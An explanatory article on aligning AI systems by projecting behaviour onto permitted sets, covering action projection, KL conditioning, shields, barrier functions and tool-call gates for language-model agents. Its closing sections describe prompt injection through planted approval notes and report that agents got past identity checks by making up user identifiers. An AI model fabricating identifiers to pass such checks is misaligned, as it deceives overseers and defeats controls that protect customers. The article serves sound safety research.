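# Projecting learned behaviour onto a constrained set as a way to align AI systems

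## What does it mean to project behaviour onto a constrained set?

Projection onto a constrained set is a family of methods in AI safety for making a trained system behave acceptably whatever it has learned. A designer defines a set of permitted behaviour, and a correction step moves anything the system outputs into that set. If a drone's controller outputs a steeper tilt than the drone can recover from, the correction step reduces the tilt to the limit. If a language model has to fill in a form in a fixed format, the software that selects its words can exclude, at every step, any word that would break the format. Some methods correct the model's parameters rather than its outputs.

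Control engineers have long used components of this kind, which they call safety filters. They are relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because any guarantee depends on the correction step. Even if the rule being corrected was trained badly or for another purpose, the resulting behaviour still falls inside the set.

That learned rule is called the policy, and it gives an agent's action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action it tries, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A language model is also a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to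 the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### The nearest permitted point

When actions consist of numbers, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, an agent that uses projection executes the action *x* in the permitted set *C* that is closest to its proposed action *a*. The closest action is the one that minimises ‖*x* − *a*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of *x* and *a*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines projection this way for agents that must respect safety limits at every step.

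Suppose *C* contains every pair of numbers whose first coordinate is at most 2, and the policy proposes (3, 1). The first coordinate has to fall by at least 1, and changing the second would increase the distance, so the executed action is (2, 1), at a squared distance of 1. The pair (2, 0) is also in *C*, but its squared distance is 2. A proposal of (1, 5) is already in *C*, so it is executed unchanged.

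The projection loses information because (3, 1), (4, 1) and (10, 1) all become (2, 1). This effect is called action aliasing, and it matters once a learner trains on the results. The projection also requires a set with a single nearest permitted point for every proposal. If the forbidden region is a round hole in the floor and the proposal lies exactly at its centre, every point on the rim is equally near, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use. Markgraf and colleagues therefore assume that the set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Designers often get a convex set by drawing a simple shape inside the true safe region, which excludes the safe actions outside that shape.

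Which permitted action is nearest also depends on how distance is measured. If a limit ties steering and throttle together, measuring steering in degrees instead of radians can change which permitted action is closest. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no sensible way to measure distance between separate options. For example, it is hard to say how far "send the email" is from "delete the file".

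### The nearest distribution

Texts have no coordinates of that kind, but a language model gives each of them a probability, and there is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a distribution *q* and the model's own distribution *p*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) ),

with the sum running over all outputs *y*. It is zero when the two agree and grows as *q* puts weight on outputs that *p* makes unlikely.

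Now forbid some outputs, and let *Z* be the total probability that the model gave to the permitted ones. Among all distributions that put no weight on forbidden outputs, the one closest to *p* is *p* conditioned on the permitted set: set the forbidden probabilities to zero and divide the others by *Z*. Call it *q*\*. The proof takes a line, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives it for single tokens. On permitted outputs *p* equals *Z* times *q*\*, so for any permitted distribution *r*,

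KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = KL(*r* ‖ *q*\*) − ln *Z*.

The first term on the right is never negative and vanishes only when *r* is *q*\*. What remains, −ln *Z*, is the distance.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is forbidden. Then *Z*, the total probability the model gave to the permitted outputs, is 0.5. Conditioning raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and the distance from the original distribution is ln 2, about 0.69. Splitting the probability evenly between the two permitted outputs would give a slightly larger distance, 0.71, and putting all of it on the second output would give 1.20. Conditioning gives the smallest distance because it keeps their ratio at three to two. The distance after conditioning depends only on *Z*. If the model had given the permitted outputs 99 per cent of its probability, the distance would have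 been 0.01; at 1 per cent, it would have been 4.6.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls *q*\* the filtered model and identifies it as an I-projection, a term from information theory. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is infinite for every permitted distribution *q*, including *q*\*, because the original model *p* puts weight on outputs that the constraint rules out.

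The two kinds of projection can give different results. Suppose a system outputs 3, 2 or 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the highest permitted output is 2. Moving every 3 to the nearest permitted number gives 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Conditioning on the output being permitted gives 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same contrast for agents with continuous actions. Nearest-point correction concentrates probability on the boundary of the permitted set, so the agent tries actions there disproportionately often compared with those inside.

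### Strict and loose projection

In the strict sense, a projection leaves permitted behaviour unchanged and moves any other behaviour to the nearest permitted behaviour, under a stated measure of distance. The word is also used loosely for any component that checks proposed behaviour and, if it is not permitted, replaces it with something that is. Both kinds of projection exist at several levels of a system.

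| Where it acts | Method | What happens to a forbidden proposal | Strict projection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Subspace projection of an update | The part in the chosen directions is dropped | Yes |
| Activations | Activation capping | The component along one direction returns to its limit | Yes, layer by layer |
| Tokens | Constrained decoding | Forbidden tokens get probability zero; the rest scale up | Yes at each step, in KL divergence |
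| Whole texts | Resampling | The text is thrown away and another drawn | Yes, in KL divergence |
| Whole texts | Output filter | A refusal or another model's answer takes its place | No |
| Actions | Nearest-point shield | The closest permitted action runs | Yes |
| Actions | Replacement shield | A preset or random safe action runs | No |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. One classical way to keep them within bounds is to take an ordinary training step and then return the result to the allowed set. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) lists this procedure among the methods that exploit a problem's structure.

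Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep one component of them from falling below a floor τ with the update *h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0), where *h* is the activation, *v* is the chosen direction and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is their inner product. The update changes *h* only when the inner product is below τ, and it then raises the inner product to exactly τ, provided *v* has length one. If *v* had length two, the update would raise the inner product by four times the shortfall.

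Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that removing the forbidden tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the unique nearest permitted distribution for that step. Doing this throughout a text does not generally give the nearest distribution over whole texts. Drawing complete texts and discarding the forbidden ones does, but it can take many draws. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* that getting one permitted text takes 1/*Z* draws on average. That is two draws in the example above, and a million if the model gives permitted texts one chance in a million.

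Most output filters don't compute a projection. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This system doesn't look for the permitted answer closest to the one Fable would have given, but it still resembles projection in having a proposal, a test and a substitute. It also raises the same worries. For instance, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests.

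A strict projection is not necessarily better than other corrections. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where agents balanced a pendulum and stabilised a quadrotor, plain replacement did better on average than nearest-point correction. How good a substitute action is depends on what it leads to. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. A filter that only blocks the agent's output causes the crash. The paper's own filter hands control to a second policy trained to recover from danger, which is also a form of replacement.

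### Penalties

Most research on safe reinforcement learning, according to Krasowski and colleagues, instead discourages bad behaviour with penalties. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something forbidden, and the agent learns to trade off these penalties against the rest of the reward.

For language models, we can calculate how much this leaves in place. A common training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, so a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that the best possible policy for this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. That factor is never zero, so the forbidden output in the three-output example keeps some probability.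 With a reward of 1 for permitted outputs and 0 for the forbidden one, the forbidden output has a probability of 27 per cent at β = 1 and about 45 in a million at β = 0.1. Its probability reaches zero only in the limit as β goes to zero, where the permitted outputs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as in the conditioned distribution.

In theory, training with a penalty approaches the projection, but in practice it may produce a different distribution. Dymetman trained a model on 27 possible sequences, nine of them valid, and deliberately made it too simple to represent the conditioned distribution. At β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent of its probability on a single valid sequence. Dymetman offers the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, but it is consistent with the loss of variety that others have measured in models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. One response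 is to train towards the conditioned distribution directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) did this for theorem proving and beat earlier methods on coverage, which is roughly the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. A standard language model trained this way still gives every text some probability, so nothing is excluded outright until a correction step is applied to its output.

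Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. With a constraint, the developer states the level the system must meet, and anyone can check whether it does. A penalty coefficient only sets how much a violation counts against the other objectives. If a developer requires that a model give no unsafe responses but writes the requirement as a penalty, the model may still give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, even though nobody stated that this trade-off was acceptable.

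Penalties have one large advantage over projection. They don't require a model of the agent's surroundings, because the agent learns from experience what to avoid. Ramirez and colleagues also grant that penalties may suit preferences that are negotiable. The two approaches are easy to combine, and many systems project the action and then penalise the agent for the size of the correction.

### Describing the permitted set

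Every method in the table assumes that someone can describe the permitted set correctly. If the limit in the first example should have been 1, then (2, 1) is a violation, but the projection will still consistently produce it.

The assumption can be reasonable for a machine whose physics is known. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including under disturbances. A check built on such a model may reject safe actions, but it will not accept unsafe ones. That guarantee is unavailable without such a model. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes a computer can test for, such as a shopping agent letting its user's bank balance drop below the monthly cost of living. It is much less clear how to test whether an answer manipulates its reader. In that case, the permitted set becomes whatever a classifier trained on labelled examples accepts,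 and Pandya and colleagues consider such criteria brittle when new hazards appear.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models reflects the same difficulty. It sets some hard constraints, but most of the document explains considerations for the model to weigh, because "rules might fail to anticipate" some situations. On this view, a constrained set suits a few clear prohibitions but describes good conduct in general poorly.

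Even when the set is correct, several questions remain. One is how much the correction reduces capability. The ln 2 in the example measures only how far the distribution moved, and the answers may have become worse, better or neither. Another is what a system learns if it is corrected throughout training. It might come to depend on the correction, or find behaviour that the boundary fails to cover. A third is how the corrected system behaves in conditions it wasn't designed for. Lu and colleagues set their activation limits from samples of a model's behaviour. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set in English do not transfer to other languages, where the model's ordinary state can lie elsewhere along the same direction.

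## How does a shield correct an agent's actions?

A shield checks each action that a policy proposes and passes on either that action or a substitute. The difficult part is working out which actions to permit, because that depends on the agent's situation. For example, a car can safely drive at full throttle on an empty road, but not towards a cliff.

### Looking beyond the next step

Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge, no action can save the car, even though it has broken no rule and a check that looks only half a second ahead finds nothing wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a car and a cliff to make this point, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes it as the fundamental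 problem of safety-critical control.

An action is therefore safe only if, wherever it leads, some later policy can still prevent failure. The states from which failure can be prevented form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system inside it. For the car, a state is a distance *d* and a speed *v*, and the set contains every pair with *v*² ≤ 10*d*. The car can therefore travel at most 20 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres, and at most 10 metres per second at 10 metres.

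*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest controlled-invariant set to define a least-restrictive shield. Such a shield leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if every possible outcome of that action lies in the set. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that meets this condition. The paper proves that training behind such a shield need not lower the reward an agent can eventually reach.

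Designers rarely know the largest set, so they usually work with a smaller one that they can verify. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that the smaller set is still enough for safety. Every action the shield accepts leads to a state with at least one acceptable action, so a system that starts in the verified set always has an acceptable action available.

### Shields built from temporal-logic rules

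Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their main example. An agent operates the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

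The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For instance, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 litres at every moment. Software then builds the shield before the agent starts learning:

1. It translates the rules into an automaton, a finite machine that follows events and enters an error state when they break a rule.
2. The designer supplies another automaton, the abstraction, which covers everything the tank might do. It includes the limits on the flow but nothing about energy.
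3. The software combines the two into a game. In each turn the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Starting from the error state, the software marks every state from which the environment can force a loss, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region, which is the controlled-invariant set of the finite model.
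5. At run time, the shield permits an action only if it leads to the winning region.

The finished shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Nobody wrote that limit into the rules; it arises because opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100 if nobody draws any water. The shield also keeps the valve open until a low tank has reached 4 litres, because closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which 3 litres may drain away.

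Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids no more actions than necessary. It rules out an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action would risk a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, which restricts the method to small, discrete problems. Oh and colleagues reserve the word "shield" for this construction, but others use it for any component that corrects actions at run time.

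### Control barrier functions

A robot moving through space has infinitely many states, so software cannot mark them one by one. A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that a system stays inside exactly when *h* never decreases at the boundary, but that condition gives no instructions before the boundary is reached. Some later versions required that *h* never decrease anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to a wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present the current condition:

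d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a constant gain multiplied by *h*. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Take a robot 1 metre from a wall that drives at whatever speed *u* its policy chooses. Let *h* be the distance to the wall, so that d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. With a gain of 0.5 per second the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5 × 1, which means that the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 2, the shield solves

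minimise (*u* − 2)² subject to *u* ≤ 0.5

and executes 0.5. Half a metre from the wall, the limit is 0.25. A robot that always drives at the limit is 37 centimetres away after two seconds and 14 centimetres away after four, and it never arrives. With a gain of 2 the shield would have accepted the original proposal, so a larger gain gives later and sharper corrections. The shield also has to recalculate often. A robot that held its 0.5 metres per second for two full seconds would hit the wall.

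When the action has several coordinates and enters the equations of motion linearly, the correction becomes a quadratic program, in which the shield minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Standard solvers do this quickly. The condition also helps when the robot is already outside the safe set. If the wall were only a line on the floor and noise had pushed the robot 10 centimetres over it, the same formula would make the robot move back towards the line at 5 centimetres per second or faster.

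The wall example is easy because the robot can change speed instantly. If the policy chooses an acceleration, the action no longer appears in d*h*/d*t*, so the condition does not constrain it. And if the brakes are weak, the robot cannot always stay in the set where the distance is at least zero. One remedy that Ames and colleagues describe is to pick an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and let *h* be the smallest margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For the car at the cliff, this gives *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, which defines the same set as before. Few systems have such a simple formula, and moving obstacles make a barrier function even harder to find.

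### When no permitted action exists

An agent inside a correctly computed controlled-invariant set always has a permitted action. But real systems leave that set when a disturbance is larger than the designer allowed for, and rounding errors can make a solver report that no solution exists. Suppose the wall robot's motor cannot run slower than 0.8 metres per second. The speed must now be at most 0.5 and at least 0.8, so the quadratic program has no solution and supplies no action.

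A common fix is to add a slack variable σ ≥ 0. The constraint becomes *u* ≤ 0.5 + σ, and the objective gains a penalty such as 10σ². The program now has a solution, *u* = 0.8 with σ = 0.3, but it is unsafe because the robot reaches the wall in 1.25 seconds at that speed.

Slack can also weaken the constraint when the robot is able to satisfy it. If the robot regains its full range of speeds, so that 0.5 is available again, the same program returns 0.64, because a small violation adds less to the objective than a larger correction would. Raising the coefficient from 10 to 100 brings the speed down to 0.515. A penalty proportional to σ, instead of σ², gives exactly 0.5 in this example once its coefficient reaches 3. A badly chosen penalty on the slack therefore makes the hard constraint soft again, with the trade-offs that penalties bring. Ames and colleagues avoid this by applying the slack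 only to a separate requirement that the system move towards a target.

Minimising slack is also different from minimising harm. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm directly with a shield for humanoid robots. When no action meets its safety condition, the shield moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In the paper's tests, a robot pushed lightly near a person kept its balance and stayed clear. After a strong push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

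### Predictive shields

A predictive shield simulates whether the system can still reach a small set of states known to be safe, such as all states in which a car is standing still. It therefore does not need a description of the whole controlled-invariant set.

In Krasowski and colleagues' version, the shield searches at every step for a sequence of actions that ends in the known safe set without breaking any constraint, and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. It executes that first action and stores the rest as a backup plan. If the next search fails, the system follows the backup plan until a search succeeds or it reaches the safe set.

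Suppose the car is 50 metres from the cliff, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the policy proposes holding that speed for one second. This would leave 30 metres, but the car needs 40 to stop, so the shield finds no safe plan that starts this way. The smallest change that works is to brake at about 2.3 metres per second squared. After one second, the car is then 31 metres from the edge at 17.7 metres per second, with just enough room to stop under full braking.

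A simpler variant, model predictive shielding, tests only whether the backup would still work after the proposed action. If not, the backup takes over at once, and the car brakes as hard as it can. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes this variant and two related methods in a single framework and compares them by the sets of states in which each leaves the policy's actions unchanged.

These shields are flexible but need extra computation at run time, because they simulate or optimise at every step. Krasowski and colleagues report that, for fast machines, the versions that also allow for disturbances often work only with linear models. Moving obstacles are also difficult to handle, since a parked car is not safe if something can drive into it. A short planning horizon makes these shields more cautious, because they reject any action whose safe continuation takes longer than the horizon.

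### Learned shields

Another way to find the controlled-invariant set is to compute a safety value function. It gives, for each state *s*, the worst margin that the system will ever meet if it does its best from now on, and it satisfies

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) },

where ℓ(*s*) is the present margin, negative once failure has occurred, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. If *V*(*s*) is negative, the system will fail whatever it does. Like a barrier function, *V* marks the safe set by its sign, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats the two techniques together. Solving the equation on a grid becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions, according to Krasowski and colleagues, so researchers train neural networks to approximate *V*.

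This makes shields possible for failures that nobody can write as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down. The team trained a world model, a network that predicts in compressed form what the robot will observe after each action. They got the margin ℓ from a classifier trained on labelled observations and learned *V* using the world model's predictions. When *V* indicates that a spill is about to become unavoidable, a safety policy replaces the ordinary one. The method had 63.6 per cent fewer safety failures than an unshielded policy trained by imitation.

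The humanoid shield of Zhang and colleagues learns to predict the peak harm of each action in each state, so it needs no separate model of the robot's dynamics. Another network then approximates the smallest sufficient correction in a single pass, which avoids solving an optimisation problem for 29 joints at every step. The shielded robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the unshielded reward in a task where it had to walk while avoiding a protected region. Zhang and colleagues call the learned value a practical estimate and don't treat it as a formal certificate.

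A learned model is least reliable where it has seen little data, so a shield that relies on it there may approve a dangerous action. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a shield to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. The shield divides the space of actions with a plane, permits every action on one side and projects any other proposed action onto the plane. As the agent gathers data, the region where the models agree grows and the shield permits more. On a cart balancing a pole and a simulated walker, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods. It aims only to keep the agent safe with high probability over a finite period, because the noise in this setting has no upper limit.

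### Replacing, projecting or masking

Once a shield has a set of permitted actions, it can intervene by replacement, projection or masking. In the wall example, replacement might stop the robot or pick a random speed between 0 and 0.5, while projection picks 0.5. Masking acts earlier, by letting the policy choose only from permitted actions.

Masking is simple when the actions form a list, because the shield can condition the policy's probabilities on the permitted actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the full range into the permitted one. If a steering command can run from −1 to 1 and the permitted range is −0.5 to 0.5, a command of 1 becomes 0.5. A command of 0.4 becomes 0.2 even though it was already permitted, so this is not a projection in the strict sense. Their formula also requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. *Excluding the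 Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to general convex sets, which suits machines such as quadrotors, where the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the others.

Replacement was the most common approach among the 47 papers in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues. Their benchmark gave replacement, masking and projection the same safe set and ran five learning algorithms ten times each. Replacement, which used random safe actions, beat projection. It also beat masking on average and had to intervene less often than either. Projection left the system at the edge of the permitted set, where few safe actions tend to remain for the next step, and small rounding errors sometimes made its optimisation problem unsolvable. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive formulation.

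Both benchmark tasks, though, consist of holding a system steady, so a random safe action probably hurts performance little. It could hurt performance much more in traffic, where stopping suddenly and steering gently may both be safe. Researchers have kept using projection. Markgraf and colleagues call it particularly common in continuous control, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents masks for discrete actions and projection for continuous ones.

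The choice also depends on whether the policy can still change. A shield that replaces or projects actions works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield, whereas masking has to intervene in how the policy selects actions. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a compromise for discrete actions, in which the agent submits a ranked list and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. If training never discourages unsafe proposals, the agent may keep making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

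### Choosing a better permitted action

The nearest permitted action may be a poor one, because Euclidean distance gives every direction equal weight. Suppose a car must correct its course by braking *x* and steering *y*, with *x* + *y* at least 1, and its policy proposed neither. Suppose the correction reduces expected future reward by ½(9*x*² + *y*²), so braking loses nine times as much reward as steering by the same amount. The nearest permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), which loses 1.25. The point (0.1, 0.9) is further away but loses only 0.45.

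Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, build these costs into the distance. Their method uses the action-value function *Q*, which gives the expected total reward after taking an action in the current state. If the policy proposed the action with the highest *Q*, the slope of *Q* is zero at that point, so the loss from a small change depends on how sharply *Q* curves. The method takes the matrix of second derivatives of *Q*, reverses its sign to get a matrix *W*, and minimises

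(*u* − *u*₀)ᵀ *W* (*u* − *u*₀)

over the permitted actions *u*, where *u*₀ is the proposal. In the car example, *W* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the method finds (0.1, 0.9). Since the permitted set is unchanged, the safety argument is too.

If *Q* is exactly quadratic, the weighted projection gives the best permitted action. Otherwise, Lin and Xu bound the loss by *L*₂*D*³/(3μ³), where *L*₂ limits how fast the curvature changes, *D* limits the size of the correction in the weighted distance, and μ² is the smallest curvature. The method is therefore most reliable when the correction is small and *Q* is sharply curved and nearly quadratic. A learned *Q* need not have this shape, so they add training terms that encourage it. In a simulated quadrotor task, the weighted projection followed the reference path more closely near obstacles than the Euclidean one and took similar computing time.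 The simulation allowed slack in the barrier constraint itself, so the proof that the system never leaves the safe set does not strictly apply to it.

### What the guarantee covers

A shield with a verified safe set guarantees that the written constraint holds at every step if four conditions are met. The system has to start inside that set, every action has to pass through the shield, and the real machine has to behave in one of the ways the model allows, including disturbances up to the stated limit. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the shield also has to receive the true state to within known error bounds to judge an action, so the designer has to verify the perception system too.

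A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. In the water-tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, and from then on the shield permits every action. The conditions for the guarantee are harder to check for a learned shield, because its model is a neural network. Nakamura and colleagues write that their robot is only guaranteed to try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

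The constraint also covers only what somebody wrote down. The tank's shield keeps the level between 0 and 100 litres, but it would not stop the water from getting hot enough to scald, because the rules don't mention temperature. Designers sometimes narrow a constraint on purpose. A self-driving car cannot prevent every collision that other drivers might cause, so its specification often excludes the ones it could not have avoided.

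*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending such filters to conversations with AI systems. In its example, a shield changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The shield would then also have to model what a person does after reading the answer.

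## Can the tool calls of language-model agents be shielded in the same way?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls. Each call names a function, such as one that sends an email or issues a refund, and supplies its arguments. Software outside the model runs the function, so a shield can check each call first. Developers usually call such a shield a gate. Some commercial platforms already have gates. Microsoft Foundry, for example, runs checks both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds, according to *guardscope* (2026).

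Shields for cars and robots rely on several things that tool calls lack. There is no measure of distance between calls, so a gate cannot look for the nearest permitted one. Nobody has equations for what a customer will do after reading an email, so a gate can rarely work out which calls make a later failure unavoidable. And the rules usually come from documents written for people, such as a company's refund policy. But a language model, unlike a motor controller, can read an explanation, so a gate can refuse a call, give the reason, and leave the agent to find another way.

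### One call through a gate

Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds only after the agent verifies the customer's identity. A customer writes that she is Maria Lopez and wants her $80 back for order 1182.

1. The agent proposes a refund of $80 on order 1182.
2. The gate finds the rule that covers refunds. It looks up who placed order 1182 and searches the history for a successful identity check on that person.
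3. It finds none, so it doesn't run the call. The agent receives an error message that quotes the rule and may name the missing step.
4. The agent asks the customer for her email address and postcode and passes them to a lookup tool, which returns a match. The gate records it.
5. The agent proposes the same refund again, and this time the gate allows it.

The result depends on which facts the gate accepts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's own statement that it has verified Maria doesn't count. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document that the agent will read, such as a note claiming that a manager has approved the refund. Each confirmation also works only once, so if a refund fails, the agent has to ask the customer again before it retries.

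Other rules depend on what influenced a call. An email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent wrote it from public documents, but may be a leak if the agent has just read a confidential file and an untrusted one. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate that keeps a graph of every message and tool result that could have affected each later step. It blocks an external email if the graph leads back to both untrusted text and sensitive data. Gates can also pass a decision to a person. The one in *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, ask for confirmation or deny it.

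None of these gates can be more reliable than the records it checks. Sah and Sah (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that agents got past identity checks by making up user identifiers. In the refund example, if an agent guessed a real customer's email address, the history would show a successful lookup. The designer could prevent this by requiring the address to appear in the customer's own messages, but would have to think of that rule first.

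### Which rules can a gate enforce?

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment. "Never issue a refund before verifying identity" is a safety property, because the first unverified refund breaks the rule whatever happens next. "Every refund request must eventually get an answer" is a liveness property. No finite history proves that an agent has violated it, because the agent could still answer later. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor which watches a program and can halt it enforces only safety properties.

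*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to tool-using agents. Ray defines enforcing a rule as letting no violation through while leaving every compliant sequence of calls unchanged. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can do this exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories still comply. The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to its factual queries.

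Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have confirmed. Monitors called edit automata avoid the problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a tool call usually has to run before the agent can continue.

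A designer can often replace an unenforceable rule with a similar enforceable one. For example, "no second payment until the agent has confirmed the first" and "the agent may not end the session while a payment is unconfirmed" are both safety properties. Neither forces the agent to confirm a payment, however, because an agent that stops acting complies with both.

The rules themselves also cannot always be checked automatically. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide for every rule set whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this for a narrower language that still covers spending caps per recipient, authentication before access, and bans on sending anything after the user revokes permission.

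### When the gate has to judge

Many useful rules contain terms that a database lookup can't check. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address", the gate has to determine whether a text contains personal data. That requires a classifier or language model, which can make mistakes, so the gate can only trade missed violations against false positives.

Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a chosen limit on the miss rate. At a limit of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything, partly because the sample was small. The method needs at least 19 harmful instructions to certify that limit even for a perfect judge, and Ray calibrated on only half of the benchmark's 35. The 10 per cent limit is more informative. At that limit Gemma-2-9B, one of the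 better judges, missed 1 per cent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones.

Ray also ran an agent 949 times with and without a gate. A strict gate cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and had no clear effect on attacks.

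In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, and sometimes the next attempt is worse. Ray therefore argues that developers can't predict a gate's performance from recordings of an agent that ran without one. Two agents may behave identically until the first block, but then one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

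### Why blocking can help the agent succeed

Ray's strict gate made the agent less useful, but a gate can also make an agent more useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four hand-written gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call and report success, even if the written policy forbids the action, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking. Without gates, 78 per cent of the agent's failures were silent, leaving the database wrong with no error message.

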